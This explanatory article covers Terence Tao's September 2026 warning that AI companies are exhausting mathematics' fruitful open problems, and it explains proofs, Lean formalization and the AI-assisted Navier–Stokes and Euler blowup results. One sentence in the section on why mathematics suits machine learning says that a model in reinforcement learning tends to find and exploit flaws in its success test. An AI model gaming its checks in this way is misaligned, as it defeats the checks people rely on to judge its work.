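# Terence Tao's September 2026 warning that AI is using up mathematics' good open problems

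## What is an open problem, and why did AI companies turn to mathematics?

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Some open problems have lasted for centuries, and whole fields have grown out of attempts to solve them. In 2026 AI systems began to solve them in large numbers, including a few of the most famous. That September the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, were using up the problems that help mathematics grow. He also objected that the companies did not disclose their failed attempts or how their systems had found the solutions.

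### Proof, counterexample and conjecture

A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion. For example, we can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Every odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This argument covers all of the infinitely many pairs of odd numbers, which checking examples could not do.

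A claim can also hold in many examples and still be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number (a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself) for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This single counterexample disproves the claim that the formula always gives primes.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao gave the example of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who computed roughly the first 100,000 primes and noticed that the number of primes up to X is close to X divided by the natural logarithm of X. For X = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 72,400 and the true count is 78,498; the relative error shrinks as X grows. Gauss had no proof, but Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each found one in 1896,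 and the conjecture became the prime number theorem. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13, was still open when Tao spoke. Primes behave in many ways like random numbers, which would keep producing such pairs forever, so "we are absolutely convinced it's true", he said, but the problem remains open without a proof.

### How a problem becomes well known

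Most questions that mathematicians pose attract little attention. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and "they weren't all winners", Tao said at a public event with OpenAI's research chief. The company published the event as *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Mathematicians have worked on some of the Erdős problems for decades, but many others have almost no follow-up literature. A problem usually becomes well known through failed attempts to solve it, because the people who make them publish partial results and explain where the known methods stop working.

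Lists of open problems can also guide research. In 1900 David Hilbert set out 23 problems at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and they set the tone for much of the century's research, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The millennium prize problems I*. The institute, a private foundation, marked the centenary in Paris on 24 May 2000 with a list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Its founding scientific board chose classic questions that had resisted solution for many years. One purpose was to show the public that mathematics still had an open frontier, according to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. The table gives each question in rough form, along with the institute's own listing as recorded in MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* on 23 November 2026.

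| Problem | Question | Clay's listing |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how plentiful the rational solutions of an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) are? | Unsolved |
| Hodge conjecture | How much of the shape of an equation's solution set can further equations describe? | Unsolved |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Do the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions? | Active |
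| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Unsolved |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is the sphere the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point? | Solved |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which governs how primes deviate from their average density, have real part 1/2? | Active |
| Yang–Mills and mass gap | Does a rigorous quantum version of the Yang–Mills equations exist, with a smallest positive mass? | Unsolved |

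Both "active" entries reflect solutions that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026.

The Clay Mathematics Institute deliberately awards its Millennium Prizes slowly. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed one, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute may appoint a committee to examine it. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction counts. The institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else published earlier, and may include that person in the award.

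Mathematicians value such problems mostly for what solving them brings. Tao told Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. An open problem with such prospects is fruitful. A proof doesn't always bring these advances, however. A computer proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, by working through an enormous number of cases, and nobody has found a conceptually elegant proof since. Famous problems also help people coordinate. "These questions are lighthouses", Tao told the New York Times, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reprinted.

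### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. The translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language goes by the name of formalization, and a shared library, Mathlib, holds a large stock of results that volunteers have already translated. The theorem about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : Int)
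    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before ":= by" is the statement that if m and n are whole numbers, each equal to twice a whole number plus one, then there is a whole number c with m + n = 2c. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) The last three lines are the proof. They extract a and b from the assumptions and use a + b + 1 as c, and a built-in arithmetic routine called omega confirms that m + n equals 2(a + b + 1). Lean would reject the proof, whoever wrote it, if it used a + b instead, because 2(a + b) is two less than m + n.

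Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem tacitly excludes zero. An AI system that allowed zero could offer 0³ + 1³ = 1³ and obtain a certified proof that Fermat was wrong. The proof would be valid, but only for a version of the theorem that includes zero. Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement carefully, even if nobody reads the proof.

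Formal proofs still greatly reduce the checking a reader has to do. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. A reader who can't tell which paper is wrong has to check all 100, and might as well have done the mathematics without the system. Ten papers with formal proofs would be more useful to a reader who has learned to read formal statements.

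Lean also doesn't test whether anyone understands the proof. Klowden and Tao note that when AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students), its proofs passed the formal check but contained numerous redundant or inexplicable steps. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress, Tao (2026) calls a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. This is a view about the purpose of proofs, which formal checking can't settle.

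### Terence Tao

Tao was born in Adelaide in 1975, began to learn calculus at seven and became the youngest person to win a gold medal at the Olympiad. He is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. With Ben Green, he proved that evenly spaced runs of numbers, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, always appear in large collections of primes. This work contributed to his 2006 Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He has also studied the Navier–Stokes equations. But his authority on AI comes at least as much from his long record of promoting computers in mathematics, which Hartnett traces in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

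In November 2014 Tao told a panel of fellow prizewinners that computers might one day check papers in place of human referees, and that hundreds of people might work on one project. The others found this preposterous. He had already taken part in the Polymath projects, in which dozens of people worked on a problem in the comments of a blog, and had seen how the labour of checking every contribution by hand limited them. In October 2023 he set out to learn Lean by formalizing a ten-page proof of his own, which took nearly a month. He had to specify which kind of number he meant when he wrote "3", and he had to look up a lemma (a small auxiliary result) to justify that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

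Larger projects soon followed. In about three weeks, volunteers led by Tao formalized a new theorem he had proved with Green, Timothy Gowers and Freddie Manners. In September 2024 he started Equational Theories, a project to determine whether each of 4,694 algebraic laws implies each of the others. The participants settled more than 99 percent of these roughly 22 million questions within days.

Tao's opinion of language models had risen before he gave the warning. In *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, Nicholson (2026) compares Tao's verdict of September 2024, "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", with his statement of March 2026 that the models were "ready for primetime". OpenAI published that comparison and had an interest in promoting it, but Tao's statements elsewhere show the same change. His warning therefore cannot be explained by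 hostility to the technology. It reflects a particular ideal of research. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote of spring 2026, Tao praised the Polymath projects because they left their dead ends in public view, where students could learn from them.

### Why mathematics suits machine learning

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a running copy of such a model that works through many steps by itself, uses tools such as Lean, and exchanges messages with other agents. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. The models of early 2026 did not learn from their own attempts as a person would. Tao told Patel that when a user starts a new session, the model has "forgotten what it just did". A failed attempt was therefore of little use to anybody unless someone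 kept a record of it.

In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) names three features that make mathematics a good subject for machine learning. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof, even when they disagree about which questions are interesting, and a computer can check a proof in Lean. The work is also entirely digital, since a proof needs no laboratory or measurements. Finally, good data is plentiful because a great deal of the research literature is available online. Tao argues that these features led AI companies to put mathematical problem-solving ahead of other applications. He had planned the talk more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but wrote the day after giving it that "with recent events the talk changed significantly".

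Objective checking matters because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The method needs a reliable test of success, because the model tends to find and exploit any flaw in the test. Lean can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for whether a conjecture is promising or a definition is good, so mathematicians still rely on expert judgment and on how well the idea holds up over time. Klowden and Tao also observe that published papers record the proof that worked and mostly leave out the trial and error that led to it. Both the training method and the published record therefore make AI better suited to answering questions than to posing them.

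Tao's three features explain why progress was possible more than why the companies wanted it. In the March 2026 conversation, according to OpenAI's transcript, OpenAI said that its models had reached gold-medal level in school contests, that it had run out of tests written by humans, and that "the real ambition is to push the frontier of science". Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University described a broader motive in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), saying that people in the corporate world see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Publicity is another motive. Tao points out that the industry's finances reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, and solving a famous open problem is such an achievement.

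### From contests to research, 2025 to early 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, all of which had known answers. Work on open questions was already under way. Between January and late May, Tao and three colleagues had tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system that writes short programs and improves them by a kind of artificial selection. According to Quanta Magazine, it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

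In October Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on a question that Yurii Nesterov had raised in 1983. Nesterov had devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but nobody could prove that the method always settles at that point. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He fed those steps back and tried again, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days. Ryu later joined OpenAI.

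Tao told his Stanford audience that about 380 of the Erdős problems had solutions in September 2025, and that people and AI systems settled some 50 more in a chaotic few months of early 2026. AI tools solved perhaps 20 or 30 with fairly little human supervision. Nearly all the problems that AI solved had almost no literature, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half. Even so, Tao said in April that current AI systems were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math", an estimate that was out of date within five months.

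Failures in this period mostly did not make the news, so the public record makes the AI systems look more successful than they were. Tao told Patel that he knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem at once, and that systematic studies found a success rate of perhaps 1 or 2 percent on any given problem. He wanted standard sets of challenge problems so that mathematicians would no longer have to rely on companies that publish their successes and withhold the problems their systems failed to solve.

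## What did Terence Tao say in September 2026?

Tao gave the warning in two threads on the social network Mastodon. He posted the first, in six parts, on 3 September 2026, while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, and discussed how an AI-generated solution might spoil that problem. He posted the second, in four parts, on 8 September, after OpenAI had announced a solution. There he turned to the whole supply of good problems.

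### The scenario of 3 September

The prize question about Navier–Stokes is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without bound in finite time. Tao began by noting that hardly anybody needs the answer for practical purposes. Atmospheric scientists already simulate fluids on computers and know from experience what the simulations can and can't do. Tao wrote that either answer would interest them, but neither would radically change how they model the weather or the climate.

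So the problem's value has to lie mostly in what people learn while solving it. Tao had described what that might be in his spring 2026 keynote. When two collaborators set out to prove a conjecture, he explained, the proof is their explicit goal, but they also learn how the result connects to earlier work and which technique deals with which difficulty. They notice follow-up questions, and both they and their readers get better at solving problems. Mathematicians had not needed to state these implicit goals, since anyone who found a proof had normally achieved many of them along the way.

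On 3 September, Tao wrote that Navier–Stokes had until recently promised to become a success story for AI assistance, in which the tools would help solve the problem and also prepare the next round of progress. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mainly AI-generated solution would appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a page from the startup network eChai, reproduces this quote and summarizes the fifth post in Tao's thread. In that post, Tao imagined a company using enormous computing power to run an autonomous harness, which is software that keeps AI agents working without a person directing each step. The company would conduct the whole search internally and keep the process private. The problem would then technically have a solution, but mathematics would have gained almost nothing.

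Tao used the strong word "contaminates" to claim that a solution that teaches people nothing also makes the problem itself worth less, presumably because fewer people will spend years on a question whose answer they already know. If the solution only failed to teach, people would still be free to look for a better one. It is hard to say how large this effect would be. Mathematicians have found hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, but probably few of them built a career on the later ones.

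Before Tao's second thread, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced examples of blowup for a class of equations that includes the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a mathematician's post from the night of the announcement, reports Tao's comment that in principle the method did not seem far from showing blowup for Navier–Stokes too. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours with 10,000 agents, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The scale matched Tao's scenario, but the agents were less autonomous, because OpenAI said that its researchers had passed key ideas between teams of agents.

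Tao told the newspaper that the effort of solving a problem teaches you something. He compared that effort to lifting a weight a hundred times at the gym, and AI to a machine that lifts the weights for you. The comparison suits Navier–Stokes, because Tao thought the answer alone had little practical use. It fits less well for a theorem that other proofs depend on, because mathematicians can build on the result whether a person or an AI proved it.

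### The thread of 8 September

Tao (2026) opened the second thread by restating his recent claim that the world's stock of "good, fruitful open problems" was being "mined in a non-renewable fashion", which could make such problems scarce. He conceded that this sounds odd, since there are infinitely many questions to ask, but noted that a country surrounded by ocean can still run critically short of drinking water.

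In this analogy, seawater stands for the endless supply of questions that nobody has much reason to care about. Tao's example was the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi. That position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, which is higher than any computer could count. The question has a definite answer, and a guess has about a one in ten chance of being right, but knowing the digit wouldn't lead to any further mathematics. Other problems are too easy for known techniques, or so far beyond them that nobody learns anything from trying.

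The thread contains several claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The table separates them and shows how firmly Tao put each one.

| Claim | Tao's wording | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is using up fruitful problems | "mined in a non-renewable fashion" | As happening now, but scarcity is only a "potential scenario" |
| AI has evened out the difficulty of problems | "flattened the difficulty landscape" | As a fact in "many areas", not in all |
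| Nobody can see where AI's abilities end | "no clear frontiers" | As a fact |
| Companies withhold their failures and methods | "refusal of AI companies to disclose" | As a fact, about AI companies in general |
| News of a project can set off a rival AI effort | "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" | As something that "we have now seen" |
| Mathematicians may stop sharing good ideas | incentives "may now be pointing" that way | As a possibility |

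When people solve problems themselves, difficulty helps them see which questions are promising. Suppose a known method handles ten related questions and fails on an eleventh. The failure suggests that the eleventh involves something new and is worth studying further. If an AI system solves all eleven in an afternoon, the eleventh no longer stands out. This is why Tao wrote that flattening an area destroys the ability to find promising new problems in it, even though every answer may be correct and welcome.

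Mathematicians could respond by looking among harder problems for the point where AI begins to fail. Tao was sure that AI-hard problems exist, because the difficulty of problems has no upper limit and some are even undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. But he saw no clear line between these problems and the AI-feasible ones. He blamed this partly on how fast the technology changes and partly on AI companies, which would not disclose the problems their systems had failed to solve or the process that led to their solutions.

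Even with better disclosure, the line between problems AI can and cannot solve would keep moving. A list of failures describes one model at one date, and the next model might solve half of the problems on it. An old list would still be more useful to mathematicians than no list, since it would show which kinds of problem had resisted a serious attempt and which had since been solved.

Tao's claim about rumours reads like a comment on that week's events, although he names nobody. OpenAI was by then in dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge over Navier–Stokes. One disputed episode could show that a rumour can set off a massive AI effort, which is all Tao asserted, but not how often this happens or whether it happens to problems that carry no million-dollar prize.

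The danger affected a way of working that Tao had promoted for years. Quanta Magazine (2026) recounts that when Timothy Gowers proposed the first Polymath project in January 2009, Tao replied that the key was to find problems that could "generate a number of simpler sub-problems". A company with thousands of AI agents could now also use a public list of sub-problems as a convenient work plan.

Tao said that identifying a promising problem was now the "scarce and precious resource." A mathematician who announces one therefore gives away something valuable, and a company with enough computing power can supply the proof. He feared that people would respond by keeping promising research directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science and do the field serious long-term damage. He wrote that the indiscriminate use of "solution-extraction tools" solves the immediate problem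 but harms the next wave of progress and people's understanding of the progress already made.

### From the posts to the headline

On 9 September the news site Decrypt made the warning widely known, under a headline that turned it into a claim about how fast AI was using up the problems. Measuring that rate would require agreeing on which problems are fruitful, then counting how many of them AI solves and how many new ones appear in a given period. Tao gave no such count when he wrote of mining. He used "non-renewable" to describe how companies were taking the problems, and he said a shortage might follow.

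Tao also addressed his complaint about disclosure to "AI companies", without naming OpenAI or Anthropic. Readers could easily infer the names from the day's news, and OpenAI's announcement was the obvious occasion for the thread. But a complaint about the industry is harder to test than one about a named company, because the companies may differ in what they publish. The word "refusal" also suggests that the companies chose not to publish the material, which is a stronger claim than saying they had not published it.

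Willison (2026), a software developer with a blog on AI, posted another shortened version on 9 September. He kept Tao's hedge, "potential scenario", and the passage on rumours and sharing, but cut the drinking-water analogy and the example from pi. Anyone who read only the excerpt would naturally object that mathematics can't run out of questions, an objection Tao had answered in the missing lines. Willison also left out the sentence about negative results and process, even though better disclosure was the part of the warning that the companies could most easily have acted on. Without it, the warning looked more like a complaint about competition.

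### How Tao's position developed during 2026

Tao began worrying about a shortage of problems only later in the year. In March, Klowden and Tao noted that people question AI's rapid development because it consumes finite resources and threatens skilled people's livelihoods. Over the next months, Tao's talks and posts dealt mostly with a glut of proofs.

In a thread posted between the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and mid-August, Tao described a move from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". He divided solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he meant understanding the proof and absorbing it into the field. AI had sped up generating proofs far more than verifying or digesting them. The First Proof challenge had already produced more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check. On the Erdős problems website,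 nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions were waiting for assessment, compared with no more than one or two at a time before. Anyone could look up that backlog, so this part of Tao's case had firmer evidence than his later claim that good open problems were becoming scarce.

His lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that July was about what should happen after someone finds a proof. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* reports that he said AI was already fairly good at producing and verifying proofs. The difficulty came in the later steps, when people have to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to want to use it, and in the best case it ends up in a textbook. He argued that the most valuable applications have to wait for the textbook, because engineers and physicists will not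 dig through recent journal papers. AI systems themselves had learned from centuries of such careful writing.

The Simons Foundation's account doesn't mention good problems running short. In July Tao was worried about proofs that nobody understands, and in September about questions that nobody will get to ask. The two worries are connected because follow-up questions, which he had listed among the implicit gains in the spring, tend to occur to people who are digesting a proof. If people don't digest new proofs, they will find fewer new problems, and the stock of fruitful problems will shrink even if AI solves old ones no faster than before.

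His complaint about secrecy also sharpened. At the congress he said that mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone, which worked until people found a way to "automate outcomes without process", and that current AI tools were "very opaque about their process". By September he was blaming the companies and their refusal to disclose. His request had hardly changed. In July he had recommended that mathematicians show what worked and what didn't when presenting a result, and his earlier call for standard challenge problems had a similar aim. He had also told the congress that mathematicians should decide for themselves where to use AI and not let "external actors" set the rules.

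After the warning, Tao published guest posts by other mathematicians on his blog. In one of them, *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) drew on a decade of conversations with biologists, computer scientists and physicists. Auffinger suggested that mathematicians look at what had happened in neighbouring fields, since nobody could predict where mathematics would be in two years or even three months.

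Tao sounded less worried about the supply of problems in the October slides for his Caltech lecture than in the September thread. He wrote that, despite the impression given by press releases and social media, most problems at the current frontier remained unsolved even after massive spending on computation. He added that the space of problems is infinite and their difficulty unbounded, so the frontiers of mathematics "will always continue to expand". This is in some tension with the word "non-renewable", but it does not quite contradict the thread, in which he also accepted that problems are infinite and that AI-hard ones exist. The frontier can keep expanding while mathematicians struggle to tell which problems deserve their time.

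The slides were harsher about the pursuit of solutions for their own sake. Tao described problem-solving as a visible proxy for more valuable goals that are harder to measure. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, because whoever solved a hard problem had usually gained some insight that others could use. Now a person with enough computing power and access to a leading model can solve many open problems quickly, increasingly often without special expertise. The number of solved problems is therefore a worse measure of the field's health, and Tao called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful". This argument would hold even if fruitful problems were plentiful, provided that companies and mathematicians kept chasing solutions at the expense of those more valuable goals.

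On 31 October, in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) introduced a report of the same name by the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body. The release he quoted lists tasks for which human expertise will remain essential as AI takes on more of the technical work. The first is identifying promising questions. In September, Tao had described the same task as a scarce resource that companies could exploit. The academy treated it as a reason to invest in people, and its priorities included education, independent verification and access to AI.

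## What was proved about the equations of fluid motion, and whose ideas did it use?

The problem that prompted Tao's warning is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. By 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had produced a breakdown without any external force. Tao had feared a solution that would give mathematics almost nothing. Whether that has happened depends on what the proofs contain and what mathematicians have done with them.

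### The equations and their terms

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, an arrow at each point in space and time, and p is the pressure. In the official problem statement, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) sets the task of finding u and p from the starting velocity, the force f and the viscosity ν, a positive number that measures the fluid's internal friction.

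| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∂u/∂t | How fast the velocity changes at a fixed point |
| (u·∇)u | The further change that a parcel of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different |
| −∇p | The push from high pressure toward low pressure |
| νΔu | Friction between neighbouring parcels, which pulls each velocity toward the average around it |
| f | An external force, such as gravity |
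| ∇·u = 0 | Incompressibility: as much fluid enters any region as leaves it |

Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u. It accounts for the way water speeds up as it enters the narrow part of a pipe, even if the flow at each fixed point never changes. The term multiplies the velocity by the velocity's own rate of change in space, so doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples the term but only doubles the friction.

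### Why a flow might blow up

A simpler equation shows what such a squared term can do. In y′ = y², a quantity y grows at a rate equal to its own square. The solution is y = 1/(T − t), where t is time and T is 1 divided by the starting value. If T = 1, y is 1 at the start, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it becomes infinite at time 1. Without the square, the equation y′ = y gives exponential growth, which stays finite at every time.

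Friction can prevent this blow-up. In y′ = y² − νy, a value that starts below ν dies away, but one that starts above ν still blows up. A fluid is harder to judge because the strength of its friction depends on scale. Halving a ripple's wavelength makes viscosity damp it four times as fast. A singularity requires ever finer structure, so the flow has to overcome ever stronger damping to form one.

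A bound on the energy does not determine which effect is stronger. A whirl of size ℓ and speed U has kinetic energy of roughly U²ℓ³, so if the energy stays bounded, U can still grow like ℓ^(−3/2) as the whirl shrinks. The fluid would then cross the whirl at a rate of U/ℓ, or ℓ^(−5/2), while friction acts at a rate of ν/ℓ², which is smaller once ℓ is small enough. In two dimensions the energy is roughly U²ℓ², so the two rates grow equally fast, and flows do stay smooth. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the three-dimensional equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but he could not determine whether those solutions stay smooth.

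The Euler equations, which Leonhard Euler presented in 1755, lack the friction term νΔu of the Navier–Stokes equations. In two dimensions each parcel of fluid keeps its vorticity, or local rate of spin, as Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) recall in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*. In three dimensions a flow can stretch a spinning column, which then spins faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. An Euler flow's vorticity can become infinite while its speed stays bounded, but a Navier–Stokes flow can form a singularity only if its speed becomes infinite.

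### The four versions of the prize problem

Fefferman's statement of the problem lists four claims, and a proof of any one of them would solve it. Two of the claims are that flows stay smooth, and the other two are that some flow breaks down.

| Version | Where the fluid is | External force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
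| B | A box that repeats periodically | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |
| D | A box that repeats periodically | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |

In A and C, the starting flow must also fade quickly at large distances, and a solution counts only if its kinetic energy stays bounded. The force in C must also fade quickly at large distances.

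Versions A and C could both be true, because A concerns only flows without a force. Every unforced flow could stay smooth even if some smooth force makes another flow blow up. A proof of C therefore settles the problem as Fefferman framed it but leaves A undecided. An unforced blowup in all of space would both prove C and disprove A, because zero counts as a smooth force.

Allowing a force does not make C trivial. A smooth force of this kind is bounded, so in a finite time it can by itself add only a finite amount of speed to a parcel of fluid. For the speed to grow without limit, the fluid's own motion has to supply the rest.

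Even so, a force makes the task easier. A mathematician constructing a forced blowup can adjust the force at every moment up to the singularity to cancel errors as they appear. Without a force, the mathematician can choose only the starting velocity, and any error in it may grow as the fluid moves. The unforced case is also closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a fluid can break down by itself. So specialists have spent much of their effort since September trying to remove the force or find out whether it can be removed.

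### The layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) describes Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results on forced blowups as building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is to build a singular flow from infinitely many waves, each much finer than the one before. On Mastodon on 8 September, Tao (2026) explained that the existing flow amplifies each small new wave exponentially, until the wave dominates and can amplify the next. The fine waves hardly affect the coarse ones, so each stage can leave the earlier ones nearly intact.

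An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a singularity. Suppose each wave has half the speed of the one before and a tenth of its wavelength. The speeds add up to a finite total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. But each wave's steepness, roughly its speed divided by its wavelength, is five times that of the one before, so the steepness grows without limit. If each wave also takes half as long to grow as the one before, infinitely many waves fit into a finite time.

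Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built such cascades for the Euler equations with a rough force. They also built them for a fluid seeping through a porous medium, using a force whose spatial derivatives of every order stayed bounded. With Fan Zheng, of the Instituto de Ciencias Matemáticas in Madrid, they found an Euler blowup that needs no force and starts from a flow that is smooth except at one point. The three then obtained a blowup for a variant of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction, again using a force that was not fully smooth.

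Making the force fully smooth is difficult because each layer leaves a small error that the force has to absorb. A smooth force has derivatives of every order, and each derivative multiplies the error from a wave by the wave's frequency k. For example, the third derivative of an error of size 1/k² has size k, which grows from layer to layer. The errors therefore have to shrink faster than any power of 1/k.

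Alpöge and Buckmaster achieved this for the porous medium equation (in a paper with Matei Coiculescu), the Boussinesq equations for a fluid with buoyancy, and the three-dimensional Euler equations. Tao called this a remarkable achievement and noted that Lean had checked the arguments, which contained significant AI input. He learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone, which he called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

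### Removing the force from the Euler equations

OpenAI's agents solved the unforced Euler problem first. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had included the Euler problem among several "easier" problems, and solving it led the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

Zheng, who earlier collaborated with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, gives the clearest account of this proof in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026). The construction also adds oscillating layers to a smooth flow, but after each addition a further correction turns the result into an exact solution of the unforced equations. The starting velocities of all the layers add up to a single smooth starting flow. If that flow stayed smooth up to the time at which the layers pile up, it would have to stay close to the flows built at the finite stages.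 This is a contradiction, because the gradients of those flows grow without limit.

This argument proves that the flow breaks down by a certain time, but does not show exactly when or where. Zheng also notes that the proof does not establish stability, so a slightly different starting flow might behave quite differently. Alpöge and colleagues later gave a more precise description of a singularity in a periodic box. In their example, the speed stays bounded, the vorticity at the origin becomes infinite, and the flow away from the origin has a smooth limit.

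Without a force, the amplification that makes the waves grow also acts on every correction. Alpöge and colleagues deal with this by prescribing where each particle should end up and then solving for the starting velocity that takes it there. The method works only while the pressure satisfies a certain bound, which an ordinary sine wave would violate. They therefore use a lopsided wave that rises steeply in a thin layer and falls gently elsewhere. This wave keeps the pressure within the bound while producing the strong shear, or sliding of neighbouring layers of fluid past each other, that the next wave needs. Zheng describes a similar endpoint condition and a similar lopsided wave in OpenAI's proof, so the two constructions are closely related.

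### OpenAI's shrinking vortex

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* instead centres on a vortex that collapses to a point at time 1. The fluid starts from rest, and a smooth force eventually produces the vortex. Fluid spirals in toward the vortex's axis and flows out along it, both upward and downward. The inward flow carries angular momentum toward the axis, which speeds up the rotation, and the outflow makes room for more fluid.

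The vortex becomes thinner faster than it becomes shorter. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. The speeds around and along the axis grow like τ^(−1/2 − h). When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the radius falls by a factor of 10 and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The volume falls nearly a thousandfold, so the energy in the core, roughly speed squared times volume, still drops by a factor of almost ten. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays bounded.

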